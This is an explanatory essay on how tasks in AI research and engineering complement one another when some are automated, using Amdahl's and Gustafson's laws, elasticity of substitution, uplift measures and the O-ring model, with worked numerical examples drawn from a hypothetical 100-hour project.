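# Complementarity among tasks in partly automated AI research and engineering

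## Workflows, tasks and what it means for tasks to be complements

AI research and engineering, the work of building and improving AI systems, proceeds as a workflow, a set of linked tasks that together produce one research result or one working piece of software. Someone picks a question, writes code, runs experiments, analyses the results and reports them to colleagues, who decide what to do next. AI now does some of these tasks very well and others poorly, and the gain on a whole project is usually much smaller than the gain on the task where AI helps most. If AI makes writing code ten times faster, the project may finish only about a third sooner.

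Part of the explanation is that coding is only part of the job. The rest is how the tasks depend on one another, which economists study as complementarity. Roughly, two tasks are complements when improving one makes it more worthwhile to improve the other.

### The tasks, and who does them

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe AI R&D in four stages. First, researchers come up with ideas and rank them, such as whether a certain technique would improve performance or what causes some odd behaviour in a model. Second, they design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. Third, they run the experiments. A small one can be as simple as starting the program, but a large one has to be spread over many machines, and someone has to watch it for signs of failure and sometimes step in while it runs. Fourth,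 they analyse the results, which leads to new ideas, so the workflow is a loop.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the same work much more finely, into over sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, split a task whenever its researchers thought the parts might be automated at very different times. That rule is sensible here too, because a task is the smallest unit of work that one can hand to a person or an AI. If AI can do half of something, it is better to count it as two tasks.

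How tasks depend on each other matters as much as which tasks there are. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes progress as depending on many steps that all have to go right together, so a failure at any one can constrain the whole loop. OpenAI also expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. A bottleneck is the task or input whose limited supply currently holds down total output.

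AI can enter a task in different ways. A task is manual if a person does it, perhaps with better tools than before. It is augmented if AI carries it out and a person then checks the result. It is automated if AI completes it and nobody checks that task's own output, although somebody may well check something further down the line. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, draw a related line for the economy at large. A better drill makes a worker more productive at drilling, whereas a robot that welds takes the welding away from the worker, and the two have quite different effects on wages and productivity. (Their "labor-augmenting" technology is the drill, so the word does not mean what "augmented" means here.)

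Epoch AI rates each of its tasks from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works end to end with little or no human involvement. A task rated 5 is automated. A task rated 4 is augmented, meaning that AI does most of the work from a high-level request and a person supervises and approves the output. Tasks rated 0 or 1 are clearly manual. Ratings of 2 and 3 are harder to classify. At 2, a person still leads the work. At 3, AI does large chunks that a person then combines, which probably means that the task needs to be split again.

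The distinction matters in practice because checking takes time. If AI writes in minutes what used to take an engineer 40 hours, and the engineer then spends 8 hours reading it, the whole task is only about five times faster, even though the writing is hundreds of times faster. Chan and colleagues expect human work to shift towards verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly.

### A 100-hour project

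An invented project will serve as the running example. Before AI, one engineer spends 100 hours on it.

| Task | Hours before AI | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | 10 | Generating ideas, ranking them, picking one to test |
| Coding | 40 | Writing and debugging experiment code, preparing data |
| Setting up and watching runs | 15 | Launching jobs, noticing failures, restarting |
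| Analysing results | 20 | Plotting, comparing runs, working out what happened |
| Writing up and review | 15 | Reporting, answering colleagues, deciding whether to go on |

A task's time share is the fraction of working time it took before AI. Because the hours total 100, each task's hours are also its time share in percent. The figure for coding is plausible. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses 50% in a model of researchers' work, roughly the median of the values people told him they found reasonable.

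Suppose AI makes coding ten times faster but does not speed up any other task. The 40 hours of coding become 4, so the project takes 64 hours instead of 100, and the engineer completes about 1.56 times as many projects in a year.

### When two tasks are complements

The definition that suits this subject is one that the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts took over from an earlier economist, Francis Edgeworth. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, call a group of activities complements if doing more of some of them increases the returns to doing more of the others. For two tasks i and j, write Y for total output. The tasks are complements if

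Y(both improved) − Y(neither) > [Y(only i) − Y(neither)] + [Y(only j) − Y(neither)].

In words, the gain from improving both together exceeds the sum of the gains from improving each alone. Moving the terms around gives an equivalent statement: improving i adds more to output once j has been improved than it did before. The technical name for this is increasing differences. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, also give a test for smooth functions, which is that the cross-derivative ∂²Y/∂i∂j is never negative. (Their version allows equality, so tasks with no bearing on each other pass as a borderline case. The strict version above leaves them out.)

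The definition suits workflows for three reasons. It is symmetric, so if faster coding raises the value of faster analysis, faster analysis also raises the value of faster coding. One can check it pair by pair, even for a long list of tasks. It also covers all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to automate a task, because it doesn't require improvements to be small or continuous.

Take the 100-hour project and let AI make coding four times faster, or analysis four times faster, or both.

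| What AI speeds up | Hours per project | Projects per 1,000 hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 10.0 | – |
| Coding | 70 | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| Analysis | 85 | 11.8 | 1.8 |
| Both | 55 | 18.2 | 8.2 |

The separate gains add up to about 6 projects, but the joint gain is more than 8. This is because faster analysis saves 15 hours either way, and 15 hours is a larger share of a 70-hour project than of a 100-hour one.

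Whether tasks are complements depends on the unit of measurement. If we count hours saved per project, saving 30 hours on coding and 15 on analysis saves 45 in total, with no extra gain from doing both. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that their condition is sensitive to the scale used to measure the payoff, and some functions satisfy it only after taking logarithms. For questions about the pace of research, the natural scale is results per unit of time. On that scale, the tasks in this project are complements, even though the only interaction assumed between them is that each result needs all of them.

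Complements can also interact more strongly, so that a company that adopts one practice alone can end up worse off than if it had changed nothing, even when adopting the full set would help. Milgrom and Roberts apply the idea of complementarity to the way Japanese companies are organised. It helps to explain why foreign attempts to copy single practices from them so often disappointed, since each practice worked because of the others. The same might happen to a software team that speeds up its coding without increasing its capacity to check code.

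Tasks that do overlapping jobs tend not to be complements. Suppose automated tests and careful human review would each catch half the bugs in a program on their own. If they miss bugs independently of each other, together they catch three quarters. The joint gain is less than the sum of the separate gains because both checks catch some of the same bugs.

### The economist's narrower sense

Many writers on AI progress use "complements" in a different sense, based on the elasticity of substitution. This number, written σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ = 0, no amount of one task makes up for less of the other. Economists use "gross complements" for σ below 1 and "gross substitutes" for σ above 1. Kwa gives left and right shoes as an example of strong complements, and butter and margarine as an example of substitutes.

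When coding becomes faster, a researcher who divides a fixed number of hours among tasks to get the most done will respond differently depending on whether σ is below or above 1. If σ is below 1, the researcher moves time from coding to the other tasks, because code is no longer the scarce input. If σ is above 1, the researcher moves time into coding, because it is now the more productive use of that time. If σ is exactly 1, the split doesn't change.

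Tasks can be complements in Milgrom and Roberts's sense without being gross complements. The simplest case is two tasks whose outputs multiply. Let output be the amount of code times the amount of analysis, and start with one unit of each, so that output is 1. Doubling either the code or the analysis raises output to 2, and doubling both raises it to 4. The joint gain of 3 exceeds the sum of the separate gains, which is 2, so the tasks meet Milgrom and Roberts's condition. But σ is exactly 1, so they are not gross complements. With ten hours to divide, the best plan is to spend five on each task however fast coding becomes, because faster coding multiplies the output of every split by the same factor.

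The joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains even when doubling both inputs only doubles output instead of quadrupling it. If we take the square root of output, each separate gain is 0.41, for a sum of 0.83 against a joint gain of 1. The condition also holds for gross substitutes. For two equally important tasks with σ = 2, the separate gains sum to 0.91 on the same scale, still below the joint gain of 1. The difference vanishes only when the tasks are perfect substitutes.

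Even if coding and the rest of research are substitutes, meaning that σ is above 1, improving them together may still bring an extra gain. σ determines how much research gains when one task improves more than the other. With σ at 0, doubling only one of the two tasks gains nothing. Kwa says that the right value for AI research is unknown, and tries a range.

### Task speedup, researcher uplift, research acceleration

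Claims that AI makes researchers "four times more productive" can refer to at least three different quantities, and the differences between them are large.

Task speedup is how many times faster a task gets done with AI than without it. In February, METR (2026) estimated it from 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff members working with the coding agent Claude Code. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR divided that by the time the person spent. The estimates for individual staff members ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true productivity gain, with good reason. People use AI for the tasks where they expect it to help, and they take on extra work because it now takes less effort. In a small sample that staff members checked by hand, 3.5 of 8 pieces of work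 would not have happened without AI.

Time shares have to be measured before AI is introduced, as they are in the 100-hour project. In METR's example, a researcher using AI spends four hours coding at a fourfold speedup and four hours in meetings. The coding would have taken 16 hours unaided, so the researcher has done 20 hours' worth of work in 8, a gain of 2.5 times. If coding had instead filled half of an eight-hour day before AI, the same speedup would cut the day's work to five hours, a gain of only 1.6 times.

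Researcher uplift is the factor by which all of a researcher's work would have to speed up to give the same gain as AI does. In the 100-hour project with coding sped up tenfold, it is 1.56, because an engineer who did everything 1.56 times faster, including meetings, would also finish in 64 hours. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies the idea to a whole company, as the speed at which its staff would have to work without AI for the company to be as well off as it is now. The post distinguishes this from having more staff, which is worth much less than having the same staff work proportionally faster. It also distinguishes it from how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, which overstates uplift because people chose that work knowing that AI would help with it. Kwa mentions, for example, a tool that draws a diagram of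 how a project's tasks depend on one another, which is nice to have but which nobody at METR would have written by hand. Surveys can try to avoid this problem by asking about value instead of speed. When METR (2026) did so in May, respondents put the value of their work at twice what it would have been without AI, though METR suspected that even this was too high.

Research acceleration is the factor by which an organisation's or a field's overall rate of progress rises. It is usually smaller than researcher uplift, because progress also depends on things that faster researchers do not supply, above all computing power. Redwood Research roughly estimates that a researcher uplift of 4 would make the search for better algorithms about 2.15 times faster, and AI progress as a whole about 1.75 times faster, because some of that progress comes from bigger training runs.

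Figures from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, show a gap of this kind. Staff estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the benchmark scores of the company's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The two figures have different baselines, since staff already had some help from AI before that date. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR, which assessed the company, gave the staff estimates very little weight, partly because individual productivity gains are not the same as faster progress by the company.

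Forecasters of AI progress mostly have data on task speedups and on how well AI does particular tasks. They need to know research acceleration, because faster research brings more capable AI sooner, which can speed up research again. How they convert task speedups into research acceleration greatly affects their forecasts. In Redwood Research's post, learning that researcher uplift was 4, rather than the roughly 1.55 that seemed likely, would cut the median wait for a fully automated coder from four years to about 1.3.

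## How total output responds when only some tasks get faster

The gain from speeding up a task depends on how much of a researcher's working day the task used to take and on how the researcher uses the hours that AI frees. In the simplest case, one researcher has a fixed number of hours and keeps the tasks in the same proportions, so each project still needs one set of code, one analysis and one write-up.

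### Fixed proportions

Amdahl's law covers the case where only some tasks get faster. It comes from Gene Amdahl's 1967 paper *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, which argued against relying on computers with many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were for what he called data management housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence. Amdahl thought designers might halve the housekeeping but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. So however fast the rest became, the whole could run at most five to seven times faster.

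Amdahl's paper contains no formula. The one that now goes by his name is, for a task with time share a and task speedup s,

total speedup = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

The denominator is the time a project takes after the speedup, as a share of its original time. The other tasks still take 1 − a, and the faster task takes a/s instead of a. In the 100-hour project, coding has a time share of 0.4, so a tenfold speedup gives 1/(0.6 + 0.04), the same 1.56 as before. If coding took no time at all, the overall speedup would be 1/0.6, or 1.67, which is the limit on what the engineer can gain from faster coding.

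Most of the gain in total output comes from the first increases in speed on the automated tasks. *Between Spark and Silicon*, a 2026 paper on AI-generated hardware designs, works through a case in which writing the design takes a fifth of the total time. It puts the total speedup at 1.235 if AI writes the design 20 times faster, and at 1.25 if AI writes it instantly, which is about 1% more.

The law also assumes that tasks are done one after another. In a team, elapsed time depends on the critical path, the longest run of tasks that have to wait for each other, and speeding up a task off that path saves no time. For example, finishing a design sooner doesn't help if it already had to wait for a scheduled review. The assumption is fairly safe for one person's working hours, since people mostly do one thing at a time.

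### Which task gets the credit

If AI removes coding from the 100-hour project, the project takes 60 hours and the engineer is 1.67 times as productive. If AI removes only the analysis, the project takes 80 hours and the engineer is 1.25 times as productive. If it removes both, the project takes 40 hours and the engineer is 2.5 times as productive, which is more than the product of the two separate factors (2.08).

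The surplus has to be credited to one task or the other, and by convention it goes to whichever was sped up second. The table below shows how many projects each step adds per 1,000 hours of work when all five tasks are made ten times faster, one after another. One column starts with coding and works down the list, and the other starts with choosing the question and works up.

| Task | Hours before AI | Projects added, coding first | Projects added, coding last |
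|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 5.6 | 78.3 |
| Analysing results | 20 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Setting up and watching runs | 15 | 9.0 | 2.7 |
| Writing up and review | 15 | 21.9 | 1.9 |
| Choosing the question | 10 | 47.4 | 1.0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 90 |

Choosing the question takes 10 of the 100 hours. Speeding it up seems to account for more than half of the total gain if it happens last, but about 1% if it happens first. (Analysis adds the same amount in both columns by coincidence, because 64 hours happen to remain each time.) The same tenfold speedup would have gone almost unnoticed a few years earlier, but an observer who saw the rate of research jump when AI learned to choose questions might well conclude that this had been the important task all along.

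The last task matters this much because it takes up most of the remaining time once the others are fast. If 1% of the work never gets faster, the total speedup can't exceed 100x. A reply in the online discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* applies this to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress whose milestones include a "superhuman coder". On that reading, an AI reaches the milestone only when it beats human engineers at every engineering task, including the one it is worst at.

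Both columns add up to 90. The order of automation changes how much credit each task gets and how much work gets done along the way, but not the end point. If a year of 1,000 working hours passes after each of the first four steps, an engineer who automates coding first finishes about 121 projects in those four years, compared with about 61 for one who automates it last. That is a good reason to automate large tasks early, but the difference doesn't measure how much a task contributes once all five are fast.

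Final output is the same in any order only because the model gives each task the same speedup whenever it is automated. If automating coding first made the analysis easier to automate, or if AI did two neighbouring tasks better together than apart, the order would affect final output as well as how much of the gain is credited to each task.

### Letting the mix of work change

If coding became faster, most researchers would write more code, for example to run an extra comparison or build a better plotting tool. John Gustafson made this objection to Amdahl's law in 1988, arguing that people who get a bigger computer tend to run bigger problems on it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the point to AI agents, which people can use to do more routine work in the same time instead of finishing a fixed amount sooner.

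Gustafson's formula for the speedup is (1 − a) + a·s. If the engineer still spends 40 hours in every 100 on coding, those 40 hours now produce code that would once have taken 400. With the other 60 hours, the engineer does 460 hours' worth of work in 100, a speedup of 4.6. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) shows that the two formulas agree once the time share is recalculated for the larger workload. At the old speed, coding would take 400 of the 460 hours, or 87%, and Amdahl's formula with a time share of 87% also gives 4.6.

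So 1.56 and 4.6 describe the same engineer with the same tool. The truth depends on how much the additional code is worth, which is where the elasticity of substitution σ comes in. Kwa and his METR colleague Tom Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, both use the economist's standard function for the purpose. Let c be the amount of code the researcher produces and r the amount of everything else, each as a multiple of its level before AI. Then researcher uplift U is

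U = (a·c^ρ + (1 − a)·r^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Before AI, c, r and U all equal 1. The function has a constant elasticity of substitution, meaning that σ is the same whether code is scarce or plentiful.

Now let AI make coding s times faster, and let t be the share of time the researcher then spends on it. The amounts become c = s·t/a and r = (1 − t)/(1 − a). The best split is the one at which the last hour of coding adds as much to output as the last hour of other work, since otherwise it would pay to move an hour across. Setting the two equal gives s·c^(ρ−1) = r^(ρ−1), which rearranges to

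c/r = s^σ.

Dividing by the speedup turns amounts back into hours:

t/(1 − t) = s^(σ−1) · a/(1 − a).

Write D for a·s^(σ−1) + 1 − a. Solving for the two amounts gives r = 1/D and c = s^σ/D. Put these into the expression for U, and because σρ equals σ − 1, the powers collapse to U = D^(1/(σ−1)), or in full

U = (a·s^(σ−1) + 1 − a)^(1/(σ−1)).

At σ = 0 both exponents are −1, so U = 1/(a/s + 1 − a). This is Amdahl's law, so fixed proportions are one end of the range. At σ = 1 the formula divides by zero, but it has a limit. For a tiny number ε, s^ε is roughly 1 + ε·ln s, so U is roughly (1 + a·ε·ln s)^(1/ε), which tends to s^a. Economists call this case Cobb–Douglas. As σ grows very large, U approaches s, because the researcher gives up everything except coding and loses nothing by it.

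The next table uses a time share of one half and a tenfold speedup.

| σ | Researcher uplift U | U if coding took no time | Time spent coding | Code output | Other output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2 | 9% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 24% | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit | 50% | 10 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5.5 | no limit | 91% | 18.2 | 0.2 |

The same tool provides three times as much benefit at the bottom of the table as at the top. Faster coding can raise output only up to a limit if σ is below 1, and without limit otherwise. At σ = 0.5, even infinitely fast coding would make the researcher only four times as productive. At σ = 1, output keeps growing as coding gets faster, but only in proportion to the square root of the speedup.

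The value of σ hardly matters for small speedups. Cunningham calculates that making half of someone's work 1.1 times faster raises output by 4.8% at σ = 0 and 5.0% at σ = 2. This follows from Hulten's theorem, a result from growth accounting: a small improvement in one task raises output by the task's share times the size of the improvement, whatever the value of σ. But making a tenth of the work five times faster raises output by 8.7% at σ = 0 and 40% at σ = 2. Coding agents now bring large speedups, so people who disagree about σ will disagree a lot about uplift.

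### Where the hours go

When a task such as coding gets faster, researchers have a reason to spend more time on it, because each hour yields more code, and a reason to spend less, because each additional piece of code is worth less.

When σ is below 1, the second reason outweighs the first. If an experiment needs only one training script, a second script is useless, so a researcher who finishes the script by ten in the morning moves on to the analysis. The first reason is stronger when σ is above 1. A researcher who can try twenty variants of an idea before lunch may stop thinking hard about which to try, because they could produce a great deal of code in the hour that thinking would take.

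The output of the faster task, which Kwa calls M, follows from the derivation above. It is the c that solved the problem, and since D = U^(σ−1),

M = s^σ · U^(1−σ).

Code output rises even when coding time falls. At σ = 0.5 in the table, the researcher spends about half as long on coding as before and produces nearly five times as much code. At σ = 0, M equals U because code can't usefully outgrow everything else. Kwa points out that code output can then at most double if the time share is one half. He also uses the relation in reverse to estimate uplift at Anthropic from an eightfold rise in code output there.

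Because hours move between tasks, the gain implied by a time share also depends on whether the share was measured before or after AI arrived. For Cunningham's fivefold speedup on a tenth of the work, the gain is 8.7% at σ = 0 and 40% at σ = 2 if the tenth was measured before. If it was measured after, the gain is 40% at σ = 0 and 8.7% at σ = 2. With σ at 0, a task that still takes a tenth of the day after a fivefold speedup must have taken over a third of it before. The speedup and the shares before and after it are enough to determine σ. For example, a researcher whose coding time fell from 50% to 24% of the day after a tenfold speedup in coding would have a σ of 0.5.

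Actual measurements of this kind are hard to interpret. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) studied open-source software maintainers between 2022 and 2024. GitHub gave maintainers free access to Copilot, its early code-completion tool, if their projects fell on one side of a cut-off in a secret ranking, so the researchers could compare maintainers just above and below it. Access raised coding's share of their activity by 5.4 percentage points and lowered project management's share by 10 points. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that σ is above 1.

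The shares alone don't show whether σ is above or below 1, because they count activities, such as uploading code or closing a reported bug, rather than hours. In the model, the ratio of code to other output changes by a factor of s^σ, so it rises for any σ above 0. The ratio of hours changes by a factor of s^(σ−1), so it rises only if σ is above 1. A fall in the absolute amount of project management would be better evidence that σ is above 1, and Hoffmann and colleagues report that their results hold for absolute counts. But Copilot may also have reduced the need for some project management directly, by answering questions that developers used to ask each other.

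*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) provides evidence in the other direction. Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 82% reported spending less time writing code. Effort shifted from creating code towards checking it, which, taken at face value, suggests a σ below 1. However, participants reported spending less time on most of the tasks in the survey, so if their working day was fixed, they must have spent more time on something else. Vella and Blincoe think this was "supervisory engineering work", meaning directing the AI, judging its output and correcting it. If that counts as part of coding, the share of time spent on coding may hardly have fallen.

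Statistical estimates of σ have not been much more informative. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) fits a model of tasks in the wider economy and estimates σ at 1.17 with a standard error of 1.64, which is compatible with values of both 0 and 4.

### When the last task stops mattering most

With fixed proportions, the last task to be sped up brings the largest gain, but this effect weakens as σ rises. When several tasks get faster, the formula becomes U = (Σ aᵢ·sᵢ^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)), where the speedup sᵢ is 1 for tasks that AI doesn't affect. For the 100-hour project, making coding, analysis or both ten times faster gives these results:

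| σ | Coding only | Analysis only | Both | Product of the separate factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 7.8 | 29.1 |

When σ is below 1, speeding up both tasks multiplies output by more than the product of the two separate factors. At σ = 1 it multiplies output by exactly that product, so each speedup has the same proportional effect whether it comes first or second. At σ = 2 the gains add, so 3.6 from coding and 1.8 from analysis make 5.4 from both. Above 2, the combined gain is less than the sum of the separate gains. At σ = 3, for example, an engineer whose coding is already fast spends nearly all day on it, so faster analysis adds 1.4, compared with 3.6 on its own.

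By Milgrom and Roberts's definition, speedups on two tasks are complements in this model only when σ is below 2. If the engineer could not move hours between tasks, speedups would be complements at any σ short of perfect substitution. Being able to move hours makes the engineer more productive and less dependent on improving every task. The order of the speedups does not affect final output at any σ, because the formula contains only the final speeds.

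### What happens when the assumptions fail

A single constant σ is convenient but probably wrong over a wide range of speeds. Cunningham warns against using one for large speedups and recommends tracing how the time spent on a task changes as the task gets faster. His results imply that a small percentage increase in a task's speed raises output by that percentage times the task's current share of time. Combining these small gains gives U = s^ā, where ā is the time share averaged over equal percentage steps in speed. This formula doesn't require a constant σ, but it does assume that the researcher keeps dividing time well. In the example with a tenfold speedup and a time share that starts at 50%, ā is 26% at σ = 0 and 74% at σ = 2.

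Assuming a constant σ can lead to large errors. Suppose that extra code is useful only up to a point. σ is 1 until coding is about three times as fast as before, then drops to 0 because the researcher has run out of worthwhile things to write. Someone who measured σ during the first phase would predict that a thousandfold speedup makes the researcher 32 times as productive, but the true figure would be 3.5. We can therefore learn little about the effect of fully automating a task from measurements taken during modest speedups.

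The formula also takes for granted that people divide their time for the greatest output. Some can't move their hours at all. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites an experiment in which access to Microsoft's office assistant cut the time workers spent on email without changing the quantity or mix of their tasks. If the hours on each task stay as they were, c is simply s, r is 1, and

U = (a·s^ρ + 1 − a)^(1/ρ).

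With half the time on coding and a tenfold speedup, this multiplies output by 1.0 at σ = 0, 1.8 at 0.5, 3.2 at 1 and 4.3 at 2. Each figure is lower than when hours can move between tasks, except at σ = 1, where the best split doesn't change. Output doesn't rise at σ = 0 because the engineer has ten times as much code but no more time to analyse what it produces.

The version in which hours stay fixed is easy to confuse with the one in which workers reallocate their time. Anthropic's fourth *Economic Index* report estimated that AI could add about 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth if σ between the tasks of a job is 1. The estimate falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 points at σ = 0.5 and rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 at σ = 1.5. The report attributes the higher figure to workers moving towards the tasks that AI speeds up most, but the exponent in its method, (σ − 1)/σ,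 belongs to the version with fixed hours. In that version, σ = 0.5 gives exactly Amdahl's law, so the report's case of moderate complements is as pessimistic as assuming that workers can reallocate their time but must complete tasks in fixed proportions.

Other people move their hours based on mistaken beliefs. In METR's trial with open-source developers in early 2025, participants overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points. Suppose a researcher plans their time as if coding had become ten times faster, when it is really only twice as fast. As before, coding initially takes half their time. At σ = 2, the researcher moves too much time into coding and ends up 1.36 times as productive, where the best plan would give 1.50. At σ = 0.5, they move too much time out of coding and get 1.18 instead of 1.37. Keeping the original split would have been better in both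 cases, giving 1.46 and 1.33 respectively. But departing from the best split is not always a mistake, because people also spend time on tools they are still learning for the sake of later gains, as METR (2026) notes in a piece on how tasks change with AI.

The same METR piece addresses the assumption that the list of tasks is fixed. It distinguishes uplift on old tasks, meaning how much faster someone could now do the work they did before AI, from uplift on new tasks, meaning how much longer their present work would take without AI. The uplift in value lies between the two. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves this for anyone who divides time optimally and whose output doubles when they do twice as much of everything. The lower bound holds because an engineer with AI could repeat the old mix of work at the new speed, so the mix they choose must be worth at least as much.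 The upper bound holds because the engineer could have done a smaller amount of the new mix before AI but preferred the old one, so the old mix must have been worth at least as much as that smaller amount.

In the 100-hour project, uplift on old tasks is 1.56, as given by Amdahl's law. If σ is 1 and the hours stay in the same proportions, uplift on new tasks is 4.6, as given by Gustafson's law, and the uplift in value is 2.5. METR's May survey fits this pattern, with a median gain in speed of 3 times and a gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

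The gap between the speedup on a task and the gain in output can be enormous when AI makes it practical to do something nobody would have done by hand. Cunningham and Whitfill call these "Cadillac tasks". One of the two researchers began building personal apps with Claude Code once it could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app took minutes instead of months, but he had never thought the apps were worth months of work, so the gain in value was modest. Cunningham also imagines spending five minutes a day on literature reviews that would take him eight hours unaided. Measured by unaided time, he would be doing about 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. But if he also spent five minutes a day on reviews before AI, σ is 1 and reviews take up about 1% of his time, so a hundredfold speedup on them raises his output by about 5%.

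It is unclear how common such tasks are. *From Exposure to Adoption* cites Danish evidence that about 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, or 17% where employers encouraged its use. The figure may well be higher among people who build AI. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long contributions to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken without AI. By those estimates, 8% of contributors' days in the second quarter of 2026 included work that would have taken more than 24 hours. Epoch AI treats the estimates only as an upper bound on time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

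People can also take on new tasks within an existing category of work. An earlier Anthropic estimate put the productivity gain from Claude at around 17%, based on a fivefold speedup on 11% of work. METR thinks this is probably too high, because people may have shifted, within a category such as translating documents, towards the tasks that Claude does best. The category would then take up the same share of the day, but the measured speedup would apply to only some of the work originally in it. Kwa raises a similar problem for code, since AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. If 20 of the 40 coding hours in the 100-hour project go to low-stakes code, which becomes ten times faster to produce, and the other 20 go to high-stakes code, which becomes only 2.2 times faster, the total speedup under fixed proportions is 1.41. Someone who timed only the low-stakes code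 would have predicted 1.56.

These formulas also assume that AI output is as good as human output. Anthropic tried to correct for this by multiplying the time saved on each task by Claude's success rate on it, which lowered its estimate from 1.8 points a year to 1.2 for use through the chat app and 1.0 for use through its programming interface. The simplest correction here is to replace s with q·s, where q is the value of a unit of AI output relative to human output. If code is produced ten times faster but each unit is worth 70% as much, the effective speedup is 7. Under fixed proportions, the uplift in the 100-hour project falls only from 1.56 to 1.52. At σ = 2, it falls from 4.6 to 3.4, because the engineer relies much more on code.

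The correction works only if a larger amount of mediocre code can replace a smaller amount of good code, and often it can't. If a bug in the data preparation makes a result wrong, writing more code with the same bug will not help, and the hours the engineer spends analysing and writing up that result are wasted too.

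## When errors in one task spoil the others

Tasks depend on each other's quality as well as their timing. The standard model of this kind of production comes from Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). It is named after the O-rings of the space shuttle *Challenger*, one component among thousands, which failed in the cold at launch and destroyed the whole vehicle.

### The O-ring model

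Let qᵢ be the quality of task i, meaning the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after someone has done that task. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a certain loss of 5% of its value. If Y* is output when every task goes perfectly, then output is

Y = Y* · q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ.

(Kremer's version also includes capital.) With ten tasks, output is about 90% of the maximum if each is done at 99% and about 60% if each is done at 95%. A single task at 50% halves output however well people do the other nine, and two tasks at 50% cut it by three quarters.

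Those two weak tasks also cut the benefit of improving any of the others by three quarters, because each improvement now multiplies a smaller number. So the tasks are complements by Milgrom and Roberts's definition. In a 2015 passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes, the economist David Autor applied this to automation, writing that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

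Multiplying the tasks together corresponds to σ = 1 in the previous section, where very fast coding could make up for slow work elsewhere. In Kremer's model, however, no task can be more than 100% right, so nine perfect tasks can't make up for a tenth that is only 50% right. Adding more workers can't make up for low quality either. Two mediocre chefs or advertising copywriters, to use two of Kremer's examples, don't add up to a good one.

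### Spending the freed hours on quality

Speeding up one task also raises the quality of the others if people spend the time they save on those tasks. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models this effect, and *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a post on the economist Alex Imas's blog, gives the model's functional form. A worker divides h hours among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. Output is the product of these qualities. The firm can pay rent r for a machine that does a task at a fixed quality θ, and the worker then spends no time on that task.

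Before automation, the best plan is to spend h/n hours on each task, which gives each a quality of a·h/n. Once machines do k of the tasks, each remaining task gets h/(n − k) hours. If we measure θ as a multiple of the worker's original quality, output changes by a factor of

θᵏ · (n/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The first part is the direct effect of replacing the worker with a machine. The second is what Gans and Goldfarb call the focus effect.

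Suppose each of the five tasks in the 100-hour project had taken 20 hours. The table shows output as a multiple of its original level for machines of three qualities.

| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Output, θ = 0.5 | Output, θ = 0.8 | Output, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 25 | 1.22 | 1.95 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 33 | 1.16 | 2.96 | 4.63 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.78 | 3.20 | 6.25 |
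| 4 | 100 | 0.31 | 2.05 | 5.00 |
| 5 | – | 0.03 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

When a machine half as good as the researcher takes over one of five tasks, output still rises by 22%, because the researcher can spend a quarter more time on each of the other four. With n tasks, the break-even quality for the first task automated is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ of the researcher's, or 0.41 with five tasks.

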